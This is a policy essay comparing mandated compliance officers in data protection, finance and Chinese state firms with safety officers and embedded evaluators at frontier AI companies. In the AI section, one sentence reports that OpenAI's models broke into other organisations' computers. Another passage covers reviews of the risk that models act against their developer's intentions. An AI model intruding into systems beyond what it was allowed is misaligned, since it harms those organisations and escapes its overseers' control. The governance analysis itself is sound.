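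Germany's 20-person threshold requires some companies to appoint a DPO when Article 37 of the GDPR wouldn't. In December 2025 the federal chancellor and state leaders decided to abolish this extra duty. The governing coalition included a cut in company DPOs in its July 2026 reform package, and the interior ministry produced a draft law on 27 November.

According to *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the legal blog de lege data, the national duty would end on 1 January 2028. This would remove both the 20-person rule and the duty on companies of any size whose processing requires an impact assessment. Companies covered by Article 37 would still need a DPO. The change is in a bill about administrative procedure, and the ministry didn't mention it when announcing the bill.

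The draft would also weaken protection for some DPOs who kept their posts. Germany's extra protection from dismissal, which the Court upheld in the Leistritz case, would cover only DPOs whom EU law requires. A DPO whom a company kept voluntarily would still have the GDPR's narrower protection, and the company would still have to follow the rest of Articles 37 to 39, including the rules on resources and instructions. Some companies might therefore keep the person in charge of the work but call them a privacy manager, who would not have a DPO's legal protections.

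The German association of DPOs, the BvD, opposes the plan. BvD's *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) argues that companies would save nothing, because all their other duties would remain and managers would have to do the work themselves or pay lawyers. It adds that the DPO is often the only data security expert in a medium-sized firm and, fairly, that nobody has shown the change would reduce bureaucracy. But the association represents the people who would lose work, and it offers no figures to show that violations would rise.

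In its response to the July package, BvD (2026) cited a 2025 study by the digital industry association Bitkom, in which most companies saw the DPO as part of the solution. If that is true, many companies will probably keep their DPO when they no longer have to, but the BvD expects cost pressure to make many small and medium-sized firms give theirs up. The two sides disagree about how many German DPOs hold their posts only because the law requires it. The number who leave after 2028 would give a rough estimate.

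The coalition also wants the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether. These made up 99.3% of German companies in 2023, according to official figures in Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026). Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, objected that a small health company can hold large amounts of very sensitive data. The GDPR's own duty to appoint a DPO depends on what an organisation does with data, so some small companies already have to appoint one while some large companies do not.

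The EU's current reform is more modest. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including clearer grounds for refusing abusive requests for personal data (Taylor Wessing, 2025). EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). These changes seem to leave the duty to appoint a DPO unchanged. A separate proposal would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 staff, up from 250, from keeping records of how they process data, unless the processing is likely to be high-risk (Mondaq). That could make a DPO's job harder, since those records are one of the main ways to find out what an organisation does with its data.

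If the German draft becomes law, researchers could test what a DPO requirement achieves. Germany raised its threshold from 10 people working on personal data to 20 in November 2019, so most companies with between 10 and 19 such people already have no national duty to appoint a DPO. Companies with between 20 and 30 would lose that duty in 2028. Researchers could scan both groups' websites before and after the 2028 change to see whether illegal tracking grew more among the companies that lost the duty.

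Researchers would have to compare all the companies in each group, including those that kept their DPO, because the companies that gave theirs up would probably be those that cared least about privacy. Including the companies that kept their DPO would make any effect look smaller, but the sample could include thousands of companies, compared with four banks in the Dodd-Frank study. Researchers would need to start scanning soon, since some companies may stop replacing their DPOs before the duty ends.

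## Compliance chiefs: does higher rank give more control?

A chief compliance officer (CCO) at a large company can have a big department, a senior title and a salary to match, which few data protection officers have. If officers fail because nobody important listens to them, companies that give the CCO a higher rank should break the law less often. *To control or to compromise?* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2021) found that these companies broke foreign bribery law more often, although the violations may have led them to raise the CCO's rank. Companies seem to have had more success with a narrower measure, requiring insiders to get a senior lawyer's approval before they trade the company's shares.

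### Where the law requires a CCO

Investment advisers registered with the SEC must still designate a CCO, as Willkie's *Recent SEC Enforcement Cases Against Chief Compliance Officers* (2025) explains. In a small firm, the owner can take the title. Compliance Week calls people who hold the post only on paper "ghost CCOs" and describes three SEC cases against owners of small investment firms who had also made themselves CCO. Two of them held four titles each and the third held five. In another case, the owner gave the job to his son, who had no compliance experience.

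Separate CCOs can be weak too. In 2020 SEC staff reported that some advisers' CCOs lacked the authority to develop and enforce policies, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC's OCIE Publishes Risk Alert* (2020). Some advisers had also grown a lot without hiring more compliance staff. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether violations fell after the rule took effect in 2004. Such a study would be hard to do because the rule covered every registered adviser at once, which left few similar firms for comparison.

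South Korea requires companies with assets of at least 500 billion won (very roughly $350 million) to adopt compliance standards and appoint a qualified compliance officer, such as a licensed lawyer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anti-Corruption 2026* that ignoring this duty is not a crime. However, shareholders can sue directors if the lack of a proper compliance system costs the company money, and Korean courts increasingly side with the shareholders.

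Kent, in *Who won with compliance law?*, quotes a manager at the Korean listed companies' association who said most listed companies opposed having a compliance officer. Other critics saw the law as a scheme to find work for lawyers. Because companies dislike the duty and can break it without prosecution, it would be a good test of forced appointment, especially given its clear size threshold. But there seem to be no published figures on how many companies ignore the duty or whether those companies break other laws more often.

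Korea also encourages compliance programmes by allowing lower fines under its competition law for companies that run one, a policy in place since June 2024, according to Bizhankook's *Is the Reward for Hard Work 'Collusion'?*. The sentencing guidelines for bribery, however, do not list a compliance programme as a reason for leniency. In one major bribery case, the court was willing to consider that the head of a large corporation had strengthened its compliance system after the offence, but it gave no credit because nobody had shown that the system worked. Edelman complained that American judges often failed to ask for such proof.

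China gives the post a more specific job. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of the central government's large companies. Its *中央企业合规管理办法* (Measures for Compliance Management at Central Enterprises), in force since October 2022, require these companies to have a CCO without creating a new executive post. The general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, takes on the title and answers to the head of the company. For every major decision, the CCO must sign an opinion stating clearly whether the decision complies with the rules.

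By March 2023, 68 of the 98 central companies had a CCO, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs boost corporate compliance management* (2023). The other 30 did not, which is a little surprising because a company that already had a general counsel needed only to add a title. SASAC had told companies to make the appointment in light of their own circumstances, which may have given some an excuse to wait.

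### Compliance programmes at Chinese state-owned firms

Researchers have studied the Chinese reforms more closely than the American or Korean rules. In *合规管理能否赋能高质量发展* (Can Compliance Management Support High-Quality Development?), Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 8,188 firm-years of data on listed state-owned firms from 2014 to 2022. SASAC published guidelines on compliance programmes in 2018, and the central companies began theirs at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare firms whose parent company had started a programme with other state-owned firms. Once a programme began, a firm's chance of a recorded violation in any year fell by about 6.9 percentage points relative to the comparison firms.

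That result is more encouraging than any from the banks, but we can learn almost nothing from it about CCOs. SASAC required companies to have one only in the last three months of the period. The programmes also included manuals, committees, staff training and, above all, supervision by SASAC, which assessed each company's compliance work and could punish violations. Managers may have behaved better because they feared SASAC. The study was also mainly about productivity, and the many checks that Zhao and her colleagues describe test the productivity result, not the one on violations.

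The productivity gain was about four times as large at firms with weak internal controls as at firms with strong ones. By contrast, in Pennsylvania and among French DPOs, the organisations that took compliance seriously seemed to benefit most. One possible reason is that the Chinese government owns these companies and can penalise a manager who only pretends to comply, while a regulator of private companies has less power over individual managers.

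Other research on the Chinese programmes also found improvements. *法治央企建设的会计信息治理有效性* (on accounting at central state-owned firms) estimates that earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look the way managers want) fell by about 26%. Zheng, Xu and Wenren (2024), in *Compliance management and investment efficiency in state-owned enterprises*, found that firms invested more efficiently. *Asymmetric impact of compliance management reform on opportunistic insider trading* found that executives did less opportunistic selling of their own firm's shares, but found no clear change in their buying. None of these studies separates the officer's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

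### Rank and foreign bribery

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bans American companies and their agents from making certain payments to foreign officials. Liu, Xu and Liu measured how senior the head of compliance was within each company's management. Companies with higher-ranked compliance chiefs were more likely to violate the act. They also paid their auditors more, even when they had not violated it. The researchers conclude that promoting the compliance chief makes room for more aggressive compliance policies, and is therefore a "compromise" rather than a "control". Dobbin made a similar argument about chief risk officers who helped their banks get as close as possible to the limit.

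But companies that face more risk of bribery also have more reason to promote the CCO. Suppose 20 of 100 companies do business in countries where officials often demand bribes, and each of them has a 10% chance of a violation, while the other 80 each have a 2% chance. If 15 of the 20 risky companies have a senior CCO, but only 20 of the 80 safer ones do, then about 5.4% of the companies with a senior CCO will commit a violation, compared with 2.6% of the rest. Senior CCOs appear to double the risk even though they have no effect. They would have to prevent more than half of their companies' violations before those companies looked better than the others.

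This explanation fits the result on audit fees at least as well as the researchers' suggestion that auditors see danger in the CCO's promotion. A company with subsidiaries in many corrupt countries is expensive to audit whatever its CCO's rank, and would probably want a senior CCO for the same reason.

Companies also promote the CCO after getting caught, as Martin reported. A general counsel interviewed for The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016) said that several of the first companies to create compliance departments did so "as part of resolving a major mishap". Under their 2019 guidance, American prosecutors consider how the CCO's pay and stature compare with those of other senior executives, according to JD Supra, so a company under investigation has a good reason to raise both.

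The dates in violation records can then make the new CCO look responsible for old misconduct. Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022) had this problem in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, a study of 2,844 listed American companies. They did not know when each violation took place, so they used the date of the penalty. If a company paid bribes in 2010, promoted its CCO in 2012 and settled with the government in 2014, such data would show a violation under a senior CCO. The same problem might explain why they found more recorded violations at companies with more independent directors. They cite a review of 135 earlier studies that generally found the opposite.

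A senior CCO may also get the company to find and report more of its bribery, so the bribery result is poor evidence that higher rank does harm. A better test would use the dates when companies paid the bribes, follow the same companies before and after they promoted the CCO, and compare them with other companies doing business in the same countries.

### Senior lawyers and their shares

Research on company lawyers is more favourable to high rank. Morse, Wang and Wu found that making a lawyer one of the top executives at an American company was associated with fewer compliance breaches, though the benefit was smaller when more of the lawyer's pay came in shares.

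Owning shares might discourage a general counsel from insisting that the company disclose a problem. Suppose a general counsel owns $2 million of the company's shares and learns of a problem that would cut the share price by 15% if it came out. Insisting on disclosure would mean losing $300,000 and the goodwill of colleagues who own shares too, while a general counsel on a fixed salary would lose only the goodwill.

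*Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality* found signs that general counsels who were among their company's five best-paid officers strayed somewhat from their role as gatekeepers. In their study of banks, Ellul and Yerramilli had treated being in the top five as a sign that a chief risk officer was strong. High pay probably brings influence, but it also gives the officer more to lose by objecting, so a law that only required companies to pay an officer well could backfire.

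In the worst cases, the lawyer profits from the misconduct. In *Why general counsels don't stop corporate crime*, Avci and colleagues (2016) studied fraud cases that led to class actions and found that general counsels had sold their own company's shares heavily before the fraud came to light, avoiding the fall in price. One of the researchers, Nejat Seyhun, said "general counsels are part of the fraudulent group". The study covered only companies with alleged fraud, so the finding does not describe a typical general counsel, but it shows that a senior legal title doesn't guarantee honesty.

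### The power to approve a trade

Insider trading rules show more clearly what a company lawyer can stop. Directors and executives may not trade their company's shares while they hold important information that the public lacks. Many companies therefore restrict trading around events such as profit announcements, and many also require the general counsel to approve each trade in advance. In *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011) compared insiders' risk-adjusted profits at companies with different policies.

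| Trades | Average return per day |
|---|---|
| No approval required | 0.03% |
| General counsel's approval required | −0.01% |
| All trades during a restricted period | 0.06% |
| Trades during a restricted period, with approval | −0.01% |

The gap between the first two rows is 7.2% over the 180 days after a trade, or about $72,000 for an executive trading $1 million of shares. The gap between the last two rows is 12.6%. Insiders' purchases also predicted whether the company's profits would beat expectations, but only when the general counsel had not approved the purchases. This suggests the approved trades relied less on secret information.

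About 24% of insider trades took place during restricted periods, and those trades were more profitable than trades at other times. So a written rule against trading in sensitive weeks didn't stop insiders from making money then, unless someone had to approve the trade.

The researchers also gave good evidence that the difference doesn't arise simply because honest companies are the ones that require approval. Companies with the requirement tended to be those where insiders knew much more than the public, and so had more opportunity to profit. The difference remained when the researchers compared companies with similar opportunities, and insiders at companies with the requirement had not made smaller profits in earlier years. The profits are calculated from market prices, so a lawyer's vigilance doesn't affect how they are measured. The study could still miss executives who passed tips to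 friends. These companies also chose the requirement for themselves, so forcing others to adopt it might achieve less.

This is better evidence than the bribery study, and it suggests that a specific power can do more than a title. A high-ranking CCO without approval power has to find out about a decision, object to it and win the argument. When an executive needs the general counsel's approval to trade, the general counsel automatically hears about the trade and can block it. If the trade turns out to be illegal, investigators also know who approved it, which gives the general counsel a personal reason to be careful.

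Approval can still become a formality. In July 2025, the SEC settled charges against an adviser's former CCO for altering records and creating fictitious forms during an examination in which officials had asked about the firm's policy on approving staff trades in advance (SEC 2025). The fraud cases show that a general counsel who approves everyone else's trades needs someone else to approve their own.

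The Chinese rule gives a CCO less control than the power to approve a trade does. The CCO has to sign an opinion on each major decision, but SASAC's measures include no rule that a negative opinion stops the decision. A negative opinion would leave a record that an investigator could use later, which may make some executives hesitate.

Refusing a trade is also much easier than refusing the release of an AI model. When a general counsel blocks a trade, one executive loses some money and the company loses nothing. Blocking a release could cost an AI company far more, so the chief executive would press hard for a different answer. The insider trading results therefore support giving officers a power of approval, but they come from decisions where a refusal cost the company nothing.

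### Whom the CCO should answer to

American companies have argued for years about whether the chief compliance officer (CCO) should report to the general counsel or directly to the chief executive or the board. By 2016, surveys showed a steady decline in the share of CCOs who reported to the general counsel, according to The Practice, a magazine from Harvard Law School.

Those who favor separating compliance from the legal department argue that the general counsel's job is to protect the company, which makes it hard for a CCO in that department to reveal wrongdoing. A CCO with direct access to the board can report bad news that the company's lawyers would prefer to keep quiet. Some general counsels reply that they already ask whether a decision is right as well as whether it is legal. *The Domains of Corporate Counsel in an Era of Compliance* recounts that they describe themselves as a "lawyer–statesman".

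The article in The Practice, based on interviews with 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American companies, argues that separating compliance from the legal department may weaken the CCO. Companies often promote one of the general counsel's deputies to run the new, smaller department. One CCO who had made that move said the chief executive would probably still listen to the general counsel, as the more trusted adviser. Other CCOs said colleagues were afraid to talk to them because those conversations are not confidential in the way that conversations with a company lawyer can be.

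Separating the roles of chief compliance officer (CCO) and general counsel could even help a company hide information. American law lets a company withhold its lawyers' legal advice from investigators, but not their business advice. If the general counsel also runs compliance, a judge may decide that a conversation was about compliance and order the company to hand over the record. A separate CCO's question to the general counsel looks much more like a request for legal advice, so the company has a better chance of keeping the conversation secret.

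Neither side has much evidence about outcomes. The article cites Rosen, Parker and Lehmann, who found that companies with a lawyer in charge of compliance felt more closely watched and worried more about breaking the rules. But lawyers were worse than other professionals at setting up programmes that prevented violations. That comparison doesn't cover whom the compliance chief reports to. The closest evidence on reporting lines is the finding that favoured bank risk officers who reported to the board, but those banks had chosen the arrangement themselves.

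Governments have chosen different reporting lines for compliance chiefs. The SEC's rule in the Federal Register (2003) requires fund chief compliance officers to report to the board, while China has compliance chiefs report to the head of the company. To find out which works better, researchers would need companies that changed the reporting line for a reason unrelated to how well they were complying, such as a new rule.

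### How officers try to gain standing

Whatever their reporting line, many compliance officers spend part of their time persuading colleagues that the job is worth doing. *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) summarises interviews with 40 ethics and compliance officers by Niki den Nieuwenboer of the University of Kansas and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University. When the officers do their job well, nothing goes wrong, which makes it hard to justify their budget. Managers tend to assume that they "don't hire crooks" and so have little to worry about. Some officers avoid the word "ethics" and talk about integrity or business principles instead.

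Officers also look for numbers that will impress their bosses, such as how many staff they trained or how many people called the ethics hotline. As den Nieuwenboer points out, more calls could mean that staff trust the hotline or that misconduct is spreading. An officer with the power to approve requests could report how many they had refused, but that number is also ambiguous. Zero refusals could mean that nobody asked for anything improper or that the officer approves everything.

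## Named safety roles in frontier AI companies

Anthropic has given one employee a power of approval over AI models, although no law required it to. General counsels at many listed companies have a similar power over executives' share trades. OpenAI has a well-paid head of preparedness with less formal authority, and a board committee that can delay a release. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to rely more on groups of managers than on a single officer. Outsiders know a fair amount about what these people are supposed to do, but very little about how often they have changed a decision.

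### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, puts the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in charge of carrying it out. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work gets enough resources, and receives reports that staff have broken the policy. The policy also requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the RSO approve each report and make the final decision on any plans that depend on it.

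The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, whom the RSO answers to, or how the company could remove the RSO. In it, the company promises to protect staff who report breaches, but does not give the RSO a fixed term. Complaints about the RSO must go to at least one board member.

The RSO can have another job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder probably has more influence over colleagues than a hired compliance officer would. But the European code of practice recommends a risk executive who does not also run research, so a chief science officer may not qualify.

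The standards that the RSO applies have become less strict. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Since February 2026, the company has said it cannot alone commit to its strictest recommendations, because rivals with weaker protections would then set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and has not yet made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

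The RSO also has less say if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the risk report.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness and the other companies

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical strategy for the company's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI's 'head of preparedness' role to tackle AI risks* (2026). Under the framework's 2025 version, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on releases, and the company's leaders, not the head of preparedness, make the final decision.

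OpenAI's head of preparedness role has changed hands often. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning less than a year after announcing the team in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that he had quietly stepped down weeks earlier and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI advertised the post that December with a salary of about $550,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025). In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026).

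Nobody therefore seems to have held the title for about ten months, which is longer than Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer. Other staff presumably did much of the work. A law could set a deadline for filling such a vacancy, but it would help only if a regulator enforced it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee's members are part-time directors who rely heavily on what the company tells them.

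The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 spread responsibility more widely. Google DeepMind sent serious risks to councils of senior staff. Meta had a leadership team approve models or ask for more safeguards. xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers. These arrangements may have changed since. They may work well, as diversity committees did in the study by Kalev and colleagues, but outsiders have no single person to question when something goes wrong.

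### Decisions that outsiders can partly reconstruct

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier it had changed its policy so that these safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that so few employees could carry out such a theft that the change hardly affected the risks in question. That may well be right, but the company was able to relax the standard just before having to meet it, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model when it was breaking its limits. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes and the board approves them.

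The best-documented case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company worries that AI that improves AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, so its policy sets a threshold. Anthropic would cross it if, for example, the pace of progress doubled and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July 2026 and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

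In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. But in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

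A small difference in the estimate mattered because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic withholds important parts of a report on such a model, it must have an outsider review the full version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The policy made the chief executive and the RSO responsible for approving the report. Outsiders cannot tell whether the RSO wanted to describe the result differently.

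Anthropic then became more cautious. By 19 November it had activated part of its policy (Techkoll, 2026, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, citing the *Financial Times*). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause could be expensive because the company had recently filed to go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The company's caution doesn't show that the RSO had much influence, since the RSO may have proposed the pause, merely agreed to it or wanted it months earlier.

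In July 2025, while OpenAI had no head of preparedness, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. But OpenAI's leaders reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' computers. It is unclear whether the head of preparedness gave any of those warnings.

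No public account seems to describe a responsible scaling officer (RSO) or a head of preparedness refusing to approve a model and then prevailing or being overruled. Companies have good reasons to keep such disputes private, since they may involve trade secrets or details that would help criminals. But without these accounts, outsiders may be unable to tell a powerful officer from a powerless one.

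### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, both companies have let outside evaluators work in their offices and publish some of their findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Evaluators often used to test only a finished model, shortly before release. But a company may use a model internally for months before then, and some recent incidents began during development.

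Anthropic announced the broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a detailed Japanese account, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic compares the six METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside the largest banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements it signed with four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's reviewers, Transluce and Apollo Research. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

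| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, apart from a few categories such as customer data and model design | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
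| What the company can remove | Information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

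All three can tell the public if the company's restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so directors can compare them with what executives have said. That could make the committee's power to delay a release more useful.

OpenAI's other two reviewers are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for doing well. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers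 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed.

Outside reviewers can test an officer's judgement, as METR did in October when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. It also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. So the chief executive and the RSO had approved a conclusion that was probably right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review, but did neither.

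The company was less open about the speed of its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on that question and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started before the October terms, and Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

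A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing evidence. Anthropic refused to provide it, and its head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Google and Meta also gave METR private information in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies approved what METR could disclose.

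Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot end their visit. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people in AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. But it published criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, so it is more than a public relations exercise.

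Reviewers such as METR can tell the public that an approved report was too reassuring, which an employee could do only at some risk to their career. But METR can't make Anthropic delay a model, and a company that had only reviewers could ignore them. An officer such as Anthropic's RSO can refuse to approve a model, though without reviewers the company could overrule the officer in secret.

### Whether the evidence from other fields applies

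The case for a mandate is stronger in frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could question every officer every month. California's safety inspectors, by contrast, visit so few workplaces that most employers can satisfy a rule only on paper without anyone noticing. An officer's salary, even at $550,000, would also be tiny compared with what these AI companies spend on computing power.

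Pressure to release is stronger in frontier AI than in most of the fields studied, which weakens the case for requiring safety officers. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Anthropic's policy also takes competition into account. An officer who follows either policy might therefore approve a model they would have stopped if the company had no rivals. Requiring every company to appoint an officer would not solve this, because each officer would still expect officers at rival companies to give way. A limit that applied to all the companies would give an officer a better reason to refuse.

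Privacy officers at leading American firms gained influence because the law was vague and executives needed an expert to interpret it. AI safety officers could gain influence in the same way. But California's safety rules seemed to help most when inspectors could check specific tasks, and nobody can yet easily check whether a company has crossed a threshold like Anthropic's. A vague standard also makes it easier for an officer to approve what the chief executive wants. On balance, this weakens the case for a general duty to appoint an officer, though a law could also require specific tasks, such as completing certain tests before any internal use of a model.

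Staff at AI companies often own shares, and a safety officer with a large holding would lose money by delaying an important model. The research on general counsels suggests this is a real danger, which weakens the case for a law that lets the company decide how to pay the officer. The law could fairly easily fix this by requiring the company to pay the officer entirely in cash.

Founder control is a harder problem. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. An officer at either company could take a complaint to the board, but a founder who can replace the directors need not worry much about them. This weakens the case for the usual remedy, a reporting line to the board, and makes a direct line to a regulator more valuable. Anthropic's trust is meant to provide some independence, but the RSO needs its approval only in particular cases.

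Frontier AI companies could cause much more harm than most workplaces, which strengthens the case for safety officers if they help at all. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and an officer reduces the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 each year. The expected benefit is $1 million a year, nearly twice the salary that OpenAI advertised. But if the critics of chief risk officers are right, and the appointment makes engineers slightly less careful, an equally small increase in risk would cost just as much. Disasters are also so rare that an officer could do the job badly for years without anyone finding out.

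Engineers at AI companies can usually find another job easily, so objecting is less risky for them than for most factory workers. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and not to use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These employees could notice if the RSO approved something unreasonable. They make an officer less necessary, because they might raise the alarm themselves, but also more effective, because they can give the officer information and support. The officer's resignation could also be a powerful warning, if people heard about it. Obsolete reported Candela's move weeks after it happened, though nothing suggests that he left in protest. A law could require companies to announce an officer's departure within a few days and let the officer publish the reasons.

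In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is specifically about a designated officer, although Anthropic's earlier proposal would have required companies to name one. The omission suggests that Amodei, who heads the company with the most powerful safety officer, does not consider the post the most urgent thing to require, though he may take the role for granted.

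### Why incident counts may take too long

Suppose a law required six companies to appoint AI risk officers, and each company had been having one serious incident every two years, or three a year in total. If the officers halved that rate, most people would call the law a success, but showing the drop convincingly would take about eight years of records from before the law and eight years from after it.

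We would expect 6 × 0.5 × 8 = 24 incidents in eight years before the law and 12 in eight years after it. To check whether chance could easily produce this gap of 12, we compare it with the gap's standard deviation. If incidents happen independently, the variance of each count (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is about equal to its expected size, so the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 24 + 12, which is 6. The gap is therefore 12 ÷ 6 = 2 standard deviations, just above the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a result statistically significant.

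If each company instead had four incidents a year, the six would have 24 in the year before the officers arrived and 12 in the year after, so the same calculation would need only one year of data on each side. In general, detecting a halving requires about 23 incidents before the law.

| Incidents per company each year | Years needed before and after | Years needed for an 80% chance of a significant result |
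|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 8 | About 16 |
| 4 | About 1 | About 2 |

The last column is included because actual counts will differ somewhat from expected ones. With eight years on each side, a law that halved incidents would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result.

Even these figures are optimistic. Nobody has eight years of comparable records, and the models at the end of such a period would have little in common with those at the start. If the law covered every frontier AI company, no similar company would be left for comparison. Better detection could also hide the improvement.

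A regulator could get more data by counting minor incidents, but an officer might reduce those and still miss the one that led to a disaster. It would be quicker to measure what the officer is supposed to change inside the company:

- the share of releases that the company delays or alters after the officer objects
- how often executives overrule the officer's written advice, and why
- how many days the officer has with the final test results before the planned release
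- how many models the company starts using internally before it has finished testing them.

Suppose each of the six companies makes ten release decisions a year, or 60 in total. If the share they delayed or altered for safety rose from 10% to 30%, the yearly count would rise from 6 to 18. The standard deviation of the difference is about 4.2, so an increase of 12 is about 2.8 standard deviations. One year of data before the change and one year after would be enough to detect it.

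These measures show whether conduct changed, not whether anyone became safer. Companies could also manipulate them, for example by recording a routine schedule change as a safety delay. A year in which nobody overruled the officer could mean that executives always followed the officer's advice, or that the officer had stopped objecting. Embedded reviewers could help distinguish these cases by comparing the officer's advice with the final decisions. They would have to start before any law took effect to provide a baseline for the officers' first year.

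## Named AI officers in organisations that deploy AI

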